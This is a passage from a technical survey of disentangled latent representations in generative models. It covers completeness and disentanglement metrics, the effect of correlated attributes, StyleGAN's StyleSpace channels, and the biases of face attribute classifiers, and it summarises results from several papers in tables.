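| 100 | 0.10 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

Three coordinates are already enough to put b ahead of a, and InfoGAN used about that many for the teapot's azimuth. Disentanglement is a perfect 1 in every row because no coordinate affects both attributes. Completeness would reveal the problem, but not always dramatically. An attribute spread evenly over sixteen of a code's 512 coordinates still scores 0.56.

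The loss can be greater for attributes that are either present or absent. Suppose glasses appear only when a exceeds 1.5. With m = 16, raising one coordinate by 2 adds glasses to about 9 per cent of random faces, and raising all sixteen by 0.5 adds them to about 62 per cent. An analyst who raised one coordinate by 2 in five random faces would probably not see glasses added to any of them.

### Moving several coordinates together

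In the sixteen-coordinate example, moving coordinates one at a time provides some of the information needed to move them together. The analyst could measure all seventeen effects and then move every coordinate in proportion to its effect. A step of total length 1 in that direction raises a by 0.86, but it also raises b by 0.51. To change a alone, the analyst must find out which coordinates belong together, for example by noticing that sixteen of them produce faint versions of the same change.

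Single moves help less when a sine and cosine encode an angle, because the right joint move depends on the current angle. They can fail completely when two coordinates encode an attribute by exclusive-or, as in the earlier glasses example.

Testing every subset of coordinates is feasible only for small codes, because the number of subsets doubles with each added coordinate. A code of ten coordinates has 1,023 non-empty subsets, while a code of 512 has 130,816 pairs, about 22 million triples and about 8 × 10²⁹ sets of sixteen. At a million sets per second, testing all the sets of sixteen would take more than 10¹⁶ years. This assumes one trial per set, but the analyst would also have to choose how far and in which direction to move each coordinate. A greedy search, which builds up a set one coordinate at a time, tests far fewer sets but needs a first coordinate that has a visible effect by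 itself.

### The dispute over completeness

Mahon and colleagues argue for requiring one coordinate per factor. If a factor may occupy any set of coordinates, they say, the number of possible sets makes the right one hard to find, and even if we find it, we may not know what any one coordinate means. They add that traversals and the common scores already assume a single coordinate, and they doubt that a code that spreads factors over several coordinates has much advantage over an entangled one.

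Ridgeway and Mozer accept that completeness makes a code easier to interpret, but they object to requiring it because it can make the code less useful and harder to train. A network that must find a minimal code has few acceptable solutions and may get stuck in a poor one. Their own version of completeness is looser and allows each factor "one or only a few" coordinates.

Other researchers don't require each factor to be confined to one coordinate. Whittington and colleagues score a model higher when each of its coordinates responds to only one factor, regardless of how many coordinates share that factor. Carbonneau and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on disentanglement, because completeness makes sense only for factors that one number can describe, and such factors are often hard to identify.

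The rotation results of Zhou and colleagues support the claim that too few coordinates make a code less useful. Their networks also converged much more slowly with the discontinuous codes, which fits the argument about training. But more coordinates were not always better, since the full nine-number rotation matrix gave larger errors than their six-number code. The extra coordinates helped by making the code continuous, so these results do not support spreading a factor such as size over several coordinates, because one number can represent size without a jump.

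Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*. They modified several models so that each factor had a vector instead of a single number. They trained each version on a tenth of the images, then trained linear predictors on 500 labelled examples to recognise factors in new combinations. On 3D Shapes, the vectors raised FactorVAE's accuracy from 39 to 96 per cent and β-TCVAE's from 47 to 98 per cent. But the vector codes are also much longer, which gives a linear predictor more weights to adjust. Length may account for much of the gain, since longer vectors improved the results further.

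The best evidence for the claim that people need one coordinate per factor comes from a study of people using sliders. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave participants a generated picture, a target and five sliders, one per coordinate. Participants tried to adjust the picture until it agreed with the target by at least 90 per cent, and could give up after 30 seconds. The study used two datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, the second of which consists of curves that add a sine wave to a straight line. Fifteen people worked on each dataset, and each person tried three codes. The table gives the percentage of targets they matched.

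| Code | dSprites | Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| True factors, one per slider | 75 | 83 |
| VAE | 51 | 63 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15 | 34 |

One participant almost immediately named all five sliders that controlled the true factors of dSprites. Another, using sliders for the autoencoder's code for Sinelines, gave up on working out what each one did and adjusted them while watching the agreement score.

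This is good evidence that people do better with one-to-one codes, but it does not isolate the effect of completeness. The data had five factors and the codes had five coordinates, so a code that kept every factor could not spread one over several coordinates without mixing it with another. The VAE's position sliders, for example, moved the shape diagonally, mixing horizontal and vertical position. Testing completeness alone would require a code with several sliders for each factor, where each slider changes only one factor.

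Ross and colleagues also ran a task that resembles a one-coordinate search. Participants saw a picture and guessed whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, using examples of its effect. Their scores did not reliably distinguish the codes. On Sinelines, in the version with sample curves, people were right 81 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and 65 per cent with the true factors. They mostly matched curves by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. The true factors also included the phase of the wave, which is circular, so its lowest and highest values gave almost the same curve. Giving a circular factor its own coordinate therefore does not make it easy to read.

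Vector codes like those of Yang and colleagues might satisfy both sides if each vector held one factor. Each vector's coordinates form a group known in advance, so an analyst with ten groups has only ten to try, and can copy a whole group from another image instead of choosing a direction within it. In practice, the vectors did not always separate the factors cleanly. When vectors replaced single numbers, β-TCVAE's DCI score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.65 to 0.31, while FactorVAE's rose from 0.44 to 0.55.

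## Low disentanglement: several attributes on one coordinate

Moving a coordinate that controls several attributes may change the picture and a classifier's score a great deal, but because the attributes change together, an analyst can't tell which of them the classifier responded to. By contrast, when one attribute is spread over several coordinates, moving one of them changes the attribute only slightly.

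### Attributes that occur together

Attributes can mix even if they are independent in the training data, because a rotated code works equally well. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025), an autoencoder learned to reconstruct weighted sums of polynomials whose weights varied independently. Its training penalised correlation between coordinates. The resulting coordinates were uncorrelated, but they encoded combinations of the weights. One coordinate had almost no correlation with any single weight, yet leaving it out made reconstruction much worse, so a table of correlations can miss what a coordinate encodes.

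If the attributes are correlated in the data, training can actively favour mixing. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove this for models whose prior makes the coordinates independent. Suppose the older people in a set of photographs wear glasses more often. A generator with one coordinate for age and another for glasses draws too many young people with glasses and too few old ones. A generator with mixed coordinates can match the photographs exactly, so it assigns them a higher probability. For two normally distributed attributes with correlation ρ, keeping them on separate coordinates costs at least

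−½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits per image,

which is 0.74 bits when ρ = 0.8.

We can also work out which mixture to expect. Let a and b be two attributes with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and define

c₁ = (a + b)/√2, c₂ = (a − b)/√2.

These two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and they fit the prior once we rescale both to variance 1. Rotations of the rescaled pair also fit it, but VAE encoders tend to use coordinates with perpendicular effects on the image. If a and b have perpendicular effects of equal size, this tendency selects c₁ and c₂.

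Face generators can reproduce correlations between attributes in their training photographs. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) used an attribute predictor to compare celebrity portraits with 500,000 faces from PGGAN, a GAN trained on those portraits, and found strong correlations between gender, age and glasses in both sets. The latent directions for these three attributes also overlapped, and moving a face along the age direction tended to make it male as well as older. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), an earlier account of the same method, found that adding glasses changed both age and gender. The side effects don't always run both ways, since moving PGGAN's faces along the age direction barely changed their scores for glasses.

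Labelling the attribute of interest does not necessarily keep other attributes off its coordinate. Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection* that the label "glasses" alone does not specify that a system should isolate glasses rather than "glasses and older". Some combinations of attributes may also be missing from the training data. The paper gives the example of CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs that contains no women with beards.

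### Coordinates that act in many places

A generator's design can also encourage mixing. PGGAN feeds its latent code into only the first convolutional layer, and all later layers depend on that layer's output. StyleGAN converts the code into a second code, w, and feeds it into every convolutional layer. A single coordinate of w can therefore affect face shape through an early layer and hair colour through a later one. For that coordinate to control only hair colour, its other effects would have to be zero or cancel out across the layers, and the usual training objective does not require this. StyleSpace coordinates avoid this particular problem because each one scales a single channel in a single layer.

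A code can also have too few coordinates. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, so a code of ten coordinates must either leave some out or encode an average of four per coordinate, and more if some coordinates are dead. Adding coordinates makes a clean code possible, but as the polynomial example illustrates, it does not ensure that training produces one.

### Experiments with correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 VAEs to measure the effect of correlation. They started from datasets with independent factors and sampled images so that two factors, c and d, tended to vary together:

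p(c, d) ∝ exp(−(c − αd)² / 2σ²),

where α matches the ranges of the two factors. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. In the main study, they trained 180 models on each version of the data, using six methods, six settings and five random seeds. Every model had ten coordinates.

The mixing score for two factors is computed from a matrix of each coordinate's importance for each factor. Each factor is linked to every coordinate whose importance for it exceeds a threshold, and the threshold is lowered until the two factors are connected through shared coordinates. The score is the threshold at which they connect, so a higher score means more mixing.

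| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Mixing increased with correlation in every row, but the increase was large only on 3D Shapes. Mixing had less room to increase on the other two datasets because their factors were already more mixed without correlation.

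The traversals matched the mixture we derived above. Even in the 3D Shapes model with the best overall DCI score at σ = 0.2, two coordinates each changed both size and angle. One moved along the line where most training images lay, and the other moved across it. The usual scores, averaged over all factors, showed no clear trend with correlation strength. When the team computed them for the correlated pair alone, only DCI clearly reflected the mixing.

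The same model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in its training data. The codes for these combinations also fell where the pattern of the training codes predicted. Size and angle were therefore still separable in the decoder, and an analyst could still have changed one alone by moving both coordinates.

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, trained more than 20,000 models, some on data with several correlated pairs of factors and some on data with one factor correlated with all the others. They also tested a remedy that needs no labels. It requires every pair of coordinate values to be possible, as in the earlier example of the ball on a field, but doesn't require the coordinates to be independent.

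This can separate correlated attributes. Suppose a and b each range from −1 to 1 and all combinations occur, though some are rare. The coordinate c₁ reaches its maximum of √2 only when a = b = 1, where c₂ is 0. Large values of c₁ and c₂ never occur together, so the mixed code breaks the rule while the clean code satisfies it. The penalty recombines coordinate values from a batch of images into new pairs and measures the distance from the most isolated new pair to the nearest real one.

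The table gives median disentanglement scores on test images without correlations.

| Model and dataset | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, 3D Shapes | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| The same with the penalty | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE, dSprites | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 | not tested | 0.11 |
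| The same with the penalty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | not tested | 0.16 |

The penalty helped in every column but did not undo the effect of strong correlation. The correlated pairs had σ = 0.1, so the most unusual combinations probably never appeared in training, and the penalty was computed without any evidence that they were possible. The first row shows that an average is a poor test, because one correlated pair left the overall score on 3D Shapes unchanged.

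*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a newer method that is less sensitive to correlation. During training, it mixes parts of different images' codes and rewards valid results, without penalizing dependence. On 3D Shapes, its DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. With only three random seeds per setting, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

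### Whether labels repair the mixture

Träuble and colleagues also tried to repair trained models with a few labels. They found the two coordinates that mattered most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those coordinates to the factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. On 3D Shapes at σ = 0.2, 100 labelled images lowered the mixing score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 lowered it only to 0.15. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of models trained without correlation.

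A few labels therefore removed most of the extra mixing, but the method fails if the mixture involves more than two coordinates or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels did better in one such case, lowering the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but it lowered the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The regression also converts codes into factors, so an analyst who wants to edit an image has to invert it.

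Training on pairs of images that differed in one unrecorded factor worked better. The pairs followed the same correlation, so a correlated factor usually changed only slightly within a pair. Even so, many of the models reached a perfect DCI score on 3D Shapes, however strong the correlation was.

Labels can also be too coarse. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of recordings labelled by activity and by user. "Walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one user may hardly ever walk briskly. Forcing the codes for activity and user to be independent within "walking" can make them lose information about pace. Their method looks for such subgroups during training, and it improved accuracy by an average of 7.8 per cent over the best alternative on seven datasets. They tested only prediction, so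 we do not know how much it would help with editing images.

### How mixing blurs an explanation

The coordinates c₁ and c₂ form the same rotated code as in the earlier example of age and glasses. Raising c₁ raises attributes a and b, while raising c₂ raises a and lowers b. Raising both coordinates by 0.71 raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged. The table shows how the scores of four classifiers would respond.

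| Classifier's score | Change when c₁ rises by 1 | Change when c₂ rises by 1 | Change when both rise by 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| b | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| a + b | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| a − b | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

If the classifier uses only a, the two coordinates change its score equally, and both attributes change in each edited image. Neither edit alone shows which attribute matters. An analyst who compares the two edits could tell that a matters, because b rises in one and falls in the other while the score rises in both. But this requires finding both coordinates, recognising that they should be compared and measuring both attributes.

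Correlation makes the second coordinate harder to find. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and we move each coordinate separately by one standard deviation. The score a changes by 0.97 for c₁ but only 0.22 for c₂. A ranking by effect would put c₁ near the top and might leave c₂ off the list, in which case the analyst would see only the edit that raises both attributes. Raising a alone by 1 takes a joint move of 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 1 if the attributes were uncorrelated. The resulting face is rarer, and the generator was trained on fewer faces like it.

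### Crediting the wrong attribute

People may also credit a change in the classifier's score to whichever attribute is easier to see. Suppose a is eyebrow shape, b is hair length, and a gender classifier uses only the eyebrows. When c₁ rises, the hair grows noticeably longer, the eyebrows change slightly, and the score goes up. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier relies on hair length.

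A similar error can occur without a generator when attributes are correlated in the test photographs. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied gender classifiers that made the most errors on dark-skinned women in a set of photographs of members of parliament. Hair length was correlated with skin tone in that set, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. The team trained two classifiers that showed the same pattern of errors and tested them on generated faces.

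They made 1,000 grids of eight faces each, combining light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Human annotators rated the faces. Within groups matched for gender and hair length, skin tone had no consistent effect on the two classifiers' errors, but both classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair. A regression on all the rated attributes also found effects of facial hair, make-up, age and gender, and a negligible effect of skin tone. For these two classifiers, an effect of hair length had looked like an effect of skin tone in the photographs. The team did not test the commercial systems that had prompted the question.

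Edited images do not always prevent such mistakes. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues asked 240 people which attributes a classifier used to distinguish two kinds of computer-drawn animal. Some saw edited images made by moving a code along the classifier's weight vector, which can change several attributes at once. Others saw ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. The two groups did about equally well overall, although the group that saw edited images identified some attributes more accurately.

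### Effects that cancel

Mixing can also hide an attribute completely. In the last row of the table above, the classifier gives a and b equal and opposite weights. Raising c₁ changes both attributes in the picture, but their effects on the score cancel. An analyst who looked only at c₁ would conclude that neither attribute matters, although the classifier uses both.

The other coordinate, c₂, does reveal the effect. But if ρ = 0.9, moving c₂ by one standard deviation changes the score by only 0.45, so less important attributes with their own coordinates may rank higher. This change is small because a and b seldom differ much in the training data. It would be much larger for a person who breaks that pattern, such as someone with a high a and a low b.

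When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, the generator often added facial hair too, and the effects of the two changes on their gender classifiers probably partly cancelled. Longer hair might lead a classifier to mistake a man for a woman, while a beard makes that mistake less likely. The researchers suggest this may be why their classifiers made no more errors on men with longer hair. Without ratings of facial hair, the result would have looked like evidence that hair length does not affect errors on men.

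### Generator, photographs or classifier?

Apparent mixing can come from the training data or the classifier rather than the generator. *GANalyzer* (Pourramezan Fard, Mahoor and colleagues, 2023) used classifiers to label about 100,000 faces from StyleGAN3. About 3 per cent were labelled angry, and less than 1 per cent were labelled as angry women. If half the faces were women and anger were unrelated to gender, we would expect about 1.5 per cent to be angry women. The training photographs may have contained few angry women, or the generator may have tied angry expressions to male faces. The classifier may also have been less likely to label the same expression as anger on a woman's face.

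Different checks can separate these causes. Suppose a classifier's age estimates tend to be higher for faces with glasses. The table shows what we would expect if only one cause were at work.

| Check | Generator mixes age and glasses | Age and glasses are correlated in the photographs | Classifier treats glasses as a sign of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label both attributes in the training photographs | no correlation | correlation | no correlation |
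| People compare faces before and after moving the coordinate for glasses | both attributes change | only glasses change | only glasses change |
| Someone adds glasses to a real face and changes nothing else | age estimate stays the same | age estimate stays the same | age estimate rises |

The causes often occur together, because a correlation in the photographs tends to make both the generator and the classifier link the attributes. That correlation may also be weaker or absent in the world. According to *InterFaceGAN*'s predictor, smiling and gender were correlated in one collection of portraits but not in another.

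The first two checks need human judgements. *InterFaceGAN* uses the same predictor on photographs, generated faces and edited faces, so a predictor that confused age with glasses could make them seem linked in all three. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided this by collecting about half a million human ratings. Their regression could then adjust for the edits' side effects, but only on attributes that people had rated. They later noticed that making dark-skinned men look female tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated and which the classifiers might have used.

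Side effects can also vary from face to face, as the "youth" direction showed. To detect this, Jeong and colleagues fit a line to each attribute's score as a face moves along a direction, then compare the slopes across many faces. Consistent slopes for two attributes suggest a stable link but don't show its cause. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) warns against drawing conclusions about how attributes affect one another, because the latent space doesn't model causation.

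The third check works best when the change is made outside the generator. Sixt and colleagues could do this exactly because their software could redraw an animal with only one property changed. Changing the background reversed 2.6 per cent of the classifier's decisions, compared with 3.9 per cent for changing the shape of the animal's blocks. But the background changes did not move the score in a consistent direction, and they explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much it moved, compared with 31 per cent for block shape. Counting only reversed decisions would have made the background look almost as important as block shape.

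*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a simple version of this check on real faces. Edited portraits suggested that frowning could change an age classifier's prediction from young to old. The team tried a frown in real life, and the prediction did change. That rules out the generator as the sole cause, but a frown also creases the skin, so the classifier may have responded to the creases. Smiling and raised cheekbones are similarly hard to separate. Make-up can imitate one sign of a smile without moving the face, and the team found red make-up on the cheeks could increase a classifier's confidence that someone was smiling.

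## What has been measured in StyleGAN's latent spaces

Ordinary photographs come with no list of true factors, so Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2021), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, used classifiers instead. To their knowledge, they were the first to measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness in a GAN trained on real photographs. They mainly studied StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr.

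### Four spaces in one generator

StyleGAN2 turns random numbers into a face in stages, which gives an analyst four latent spaces to choose from.

| Space | What a code consists of | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Z | random draws from a normal distribution | 512 |
| W | the output of a mapping network that takes z as input | 512 |
| W+ | a separate w for each of the generator's 18 layers | 9,216 |
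| S (StyleSpace) | scaling values that each layer computes from its w | 9,088 |

In ordinary use, every layer receives the same w. Researchers give the layers different codes mainly to blend two faces or to find codes that reproduce a photograph. Each layer applies an affine transformation to its w, so each scaling value is a weighted sum of w's 512 numbers plus a constant. Of the 9,088 scaling values, 6,048 scale the feature maps from which the generator builds the image. The other 3,040 act where the generator converts feature maps to colours, and Wu and colleagues found that changing them affects only colour.

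Changing one coordinate of S alters a single channel, which is usually impossible in W. The 512 numbers of w determine all 9,088 values in S, so the S codes of ordinary faces occupy only a thin slice of the space, and changing one value alone generally moves the code out of that slice. Training did not include such codes, so whether the generator produces good faces from them has to be tested.

### The scores

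Wu and colleagues generated faces from 500,000 random codes and ran 40 classifiers on each face, one for each attribute labelled in CelebA. They kept the 31 attributes that were present in between 5 and 95 per cent of the faces. For each attribute, they used only the 2 per cent of faces with the highest classifier scores and the 2 per cent with the lowest, because the classifiers are least certain in between. That gave 10,000 faces at each end, which they split equally between training and testing the probes.

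A separate comparison of W+ with S used codes made of 18 independently drawn w's. The resulting faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. The last two columns below give the effective numbers calculated from the scores with the earlier formula.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Attributes per coordinate | Coordinates per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
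| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 10.7 | 138 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 4.9 | 15 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| W+ (second set of faces) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 4.4 | 27 |
| S (second set of faces) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

S scores highest on all three measures in both comparisons. A typical attribute depends on about 138 coordinates in Z, 15 in W and 3 in S, so a search of single coordinates is much more likely to succeed in S. Even when an attribute depends on only three coordinates, the search can still rank it below a less important one, as in the earlier example of a classifier that used two attributes.

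These effective numbers are calculated from average scores. A completeness of 0.87 would also result if five of the 31 attributes were each spread over 100 coordinates and the other 26 had an effective number of about 1.7. The calculation also assumes that the scores cover all 9,088 coordinates. This is consistent with the published code, which passes an entire flattened file of S values to the scoring script. If the scores left out the colour channels, the effective number for S would be 3.1 instead of 3.3.

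The figure for Z is the least reliable. W and S are computed from Z, so Z contains at least as much information about the face as they do. Its informativeness is low because the probes could not extract that information. They were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Importances from such weak probes are poor evidence of where an attribute is stored. The probes for W and S were nearly always right, but they were tested only on the easiest cases, because the test left out the middle 96 per cent of faces.

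The length of S may have raised its disentanglement score. Joshi and colleagues found that disentanglement rises when the same factors are mixed linearly into a longer code, and S is a linear mixture of W with about eighteen times as many coordinates. Comparing S with W+ largely removes this advantage, because W+ is slightly longer than S and holds the same information about the image. S leads W+ by 0.17 in completeness but by only 0.09 in disentanglement, where it leads W by 0.21. The two comparisons use different sets of faces, so the smaller lead is only suggestive, but length probably explains some of S's lead over W.

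The disentanglement score for S may also be too low, because CelebA's labels overlap. For example, the same channel was the best control for both black and blond hair. A channel that only makes hair lighter or darker controls a single attribute, but it is scored as mixed because it affects two labels.

### Finding the channels for an attribute

The scores depend on what a probe uses, and a probe may use a coordinate that has no effect on the picture. Wu and colleagues therefore also looked for channels that change a given attribute when moved. They collected 1,000 generated faces that strongly showed the attribute and standardised each channel, so that its mean over all faces was 0 and its standard deviation 1. They then ranked the 6,048 feature-map channels by

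θ_u = |μ_u| / σ_u,

where μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation of channel u over the 1,000 examples. A channel ranks high if its value in these faces is both unusual and consistent. Finally, they moved each of the top 30 channels and judged by eye whether it controlled the attribute.

This ranking favours attributes that a single channel controls. Suppose an attribute depends equally on m independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the examples are the 2 per cent of faces that show it most. With m = 1, the coordinate's ratio is 7.3. With m = 4, each coordinate's ratio is 1.4, and with m = 16 it is 0.6. A coordinate that controls a different attribute but has a correlation of 0.5 with this one also has a ratio of 1.4, so when m = 16 it would rank above all the coordinates that the analyst wants.

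The team dropped nine attributes that were rare or nearly universal, two that were too subjective, such as "attractive", and three that describe an intermediate or very common state, such as "mouth slightly open". They tried the remaining 26 and found at least one controlling channel for 16.

| Attributes | Channels found for each |
|---|---|
| gender, smiling, lipstick, black hair, grey hair, sideburns, goatee, double chin, earrings, hat | 1 |
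| blond hair | 2 |
| eyeglasses, suit or tie, receding hairline | 4 |
| wavy hair | 5 |
| bangs | 8 |
| young, chubby, high cheekbones, big nose, big lips, bags under eyes, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, brown hair, straight hair | 0 |

For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel was a working control, so this search was often easy. Not all the controls were ideal, though. The one for hats changed the size of the hat, and the one for earrings was entangled with gender.

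Wu and colleagues explained the ten failures by correlations between attributes in FFHQ, such as those between high cheekbones and smiling, and between big lips and skin colour. The search failed for "young" but found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, all of which are correlated with age. The team concluded that changing "young" requires moving several channels.

The eyebrow attributes, by contrast, failed because the ranking missed their channels. The team's second method, which searches for channels that act on one part of the picture, found one for arched eyebrows and another for bushy ones. It computes how strongly each small region of the image responds to a channel, and compares this map with an automatic outline of the hair, mouth and other parts. A channel counts as local if the same part responds most in a majority of 1,000 faces and the next most frequent part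 does so at most half as often. The ranking therefore accounts for at least two of the ten failures, and at least 18 of the 26 attributes have a channel of their own.

The second method classified 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31 per cent) as local, most of them acting on clothes or hair. The share was lower in models of cars (15 per cent) and bedrooms (8 per cent). For each part of the face, the team judged that between four and ten of the ten most local channels made a meaningful change.

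### One hairstyle or eight?

Wu and colleagues say that the eight channels for bangs are not redundant, because each controls a different hairstyle. If so, they look like one attribute spread over several coordinates because the label "bangs" is too broad, as "voice" and "lighting" were earlier.

In *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), by contrast, point out that S has more than 300 channels for hair alone and call the coverage redundant. They group channels that make similar changes so that a user needs to look at only a few from each group. But their measure of similarity mainly reflects which parts of the picture change, so two channels that alter the same strands of hair in different ways could be grouped together. The grouping therefore does not show that the channels are duplicates.

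### Attribute dependency

To measure a control's side effects, Wu and colleagues proposed attribute dependency. They start with faces that show little of a target attribute t and move each one until the classifier's score for t has changed by a set amount. The score here is the logit, the classifier's raw output before conversion to a probability. They then measure how far the logits of the other k attributes have moved:

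mean-AD = E[ (1/k) Σ_{i≠t} |Δl_i| / σ(l_i) ],

where Δl_i is the change in the logit for attribute i, σ(l_i) is that logit's standard deviation over many generated faces, and E is the average over the edited faces. (The published formula omits the absolute-value signs, but without them opposite changes would cancel.) A second version, max-AD, takes the largest change instead of the average. Lower is better for both.

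Fixing the change in the target makes the comparison fair, since a method could otherwise reduce its side effects by barely editing the face. As a control, the team kept the latent code the same and redrew only the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds to details such as hair texture. The classifiers' outputs still changed a little, which sets a floor for the measure.

StyleSpace Analysis compared single S channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, which move the code along directions that combine many coordinates. It tested edits to gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing each by up to one standard deviation. The single channels had the lowest mean-AD at every strength for all three attributes, and lower max-AD as well. The other two methods also made unwanted changes that were visible in the images. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles and its lipstick edit changed the person's identity,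 while GANSpace's lipstick edit lightened the face.

That is good evidence that a single channel gives a cleaner edit when the attribute has one. But all three target attributes had their own channel, so the comparison doesn't cover attributes like "young" or "chubby", which may only be editable with a direction.

### Classifiers as a stand-in for the truth

All these numbers rely on classifiers that can confuse attributes. The supplement to *StyleSpace Analysis* shows this for lipstick. A negative logit should mean that lipstick is present, and it usually does for women, but the classifier may return a positive logit for a man wearing lipstick. One face with strong lipstick had a logit of 2.06, which rose to 4.39 as the lipstick faded, so the classifier detected no lipstick at any point. For another face, the logit went from −4.96 to 0.79, so the classification changed from lipstick to no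 lipstick. The grey-hair classifier has the opposite bias and may miss grey hair on women.

Wu and colleagues instead use the change in the logit, which tracks the visible change better than the logit's sign does. This helps with measuring attribute dependency, but not with the disentanglement and completeness scores, which use the faces at the two extremes of each classifier's range. If the faces with the strongest "lipstick" scores are nearly all women and those with the weakest are nearly all men, a probe can predict the label from gender alone. The importance matrix then marks gender coordinates as important for lipstick, even if the generator represents the two separately.

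The labels used to train the classifiers are unreliable too. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images. They disagreed on eyeglasses in 3 images, on "young" in 169 and on high cheekbones in 512, about as often as if they had labelled cheekbones at random. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95 per cent agreement.

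The median number of disagreements is about 80 for the 16 attributes with a controlling channel in the StyleSpace results, and 284 for the ten without one. The generator may lack a channel for "high cheekbones" partly because people do not agree on what high cheekbones are. The relationship is loose, though, since wavy hair has five channels despite 299 disagreements, and chubby has none with 110. Rare attributes such as hats also produce few disagreements because most images clearly lack them.

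The search can find the right channel even when many labels are wrong. Wu, Bezold and colleagues checked 500 images that CelebA labels as showing a goatee and found that 57 per cent of the labels were wrong, yet the StyleSpace search still put a goatee channel at the top of its ranking.

### Real photographs in S

An analyst must invert a real photograph before editing it in S. Wu and colleagues inverted photographs by adjusting the code step by step in W, W+ and S. Reconstructions were most accurate in S, followed by W+ and then W, but the order was reversed for how natural later edits looked. S has 9,088 numbers to adjust, so the search can match a photograph using a code far from any that the generator normally receives, and editing such a code tends to produce artefacts.

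They compromised by training an encoder that maps photographs into S, then adjusting the resulting code for only 50 steps instead of a few thousand. The encoder keeps the code near those of ordinary generated faces, and the short adjustment restores detail. Avoiding artefacts matters as much as the scores when explaining a classifier's decision about a particular photograph, because an artefact can also change the classifier's output.

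### Newer generators

Later work applied the same scores to StyleGAN3 and to GANs that generate a three-dimensional scene viewable from any angle. The last column again converts average completeness into an effective number.

| Generator and space | Coordinates | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Coordinates per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, aligned faces, W | 512 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 35 |
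| StyleGAN3, aligned faces, S | 9,894 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 9.1 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned faces, W | 512 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 40 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned faces, S | 9,894 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| π-GAN, S | 4,608 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| MVCGAN, S | 4,864 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| EG3D, W | 512 or 7,168 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 21 or 77 |

*Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for two StyleGAN3 models, one trained on faces aligned to a standard position and the other on faces as they appeared in the original photographs. In both, W was more entangled than in StyleGAN2, and S was again the best space. In the aligned model, S scored higher than StyleGAN2's S on disentanglement (0.89 against 0.75) but lower on completeness (0.76 against 0.87). By these scores, each StyleGAN3 channel comes closer to controlling a single attribute, but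 changing a typical attribute takes about nine channels instead of three.

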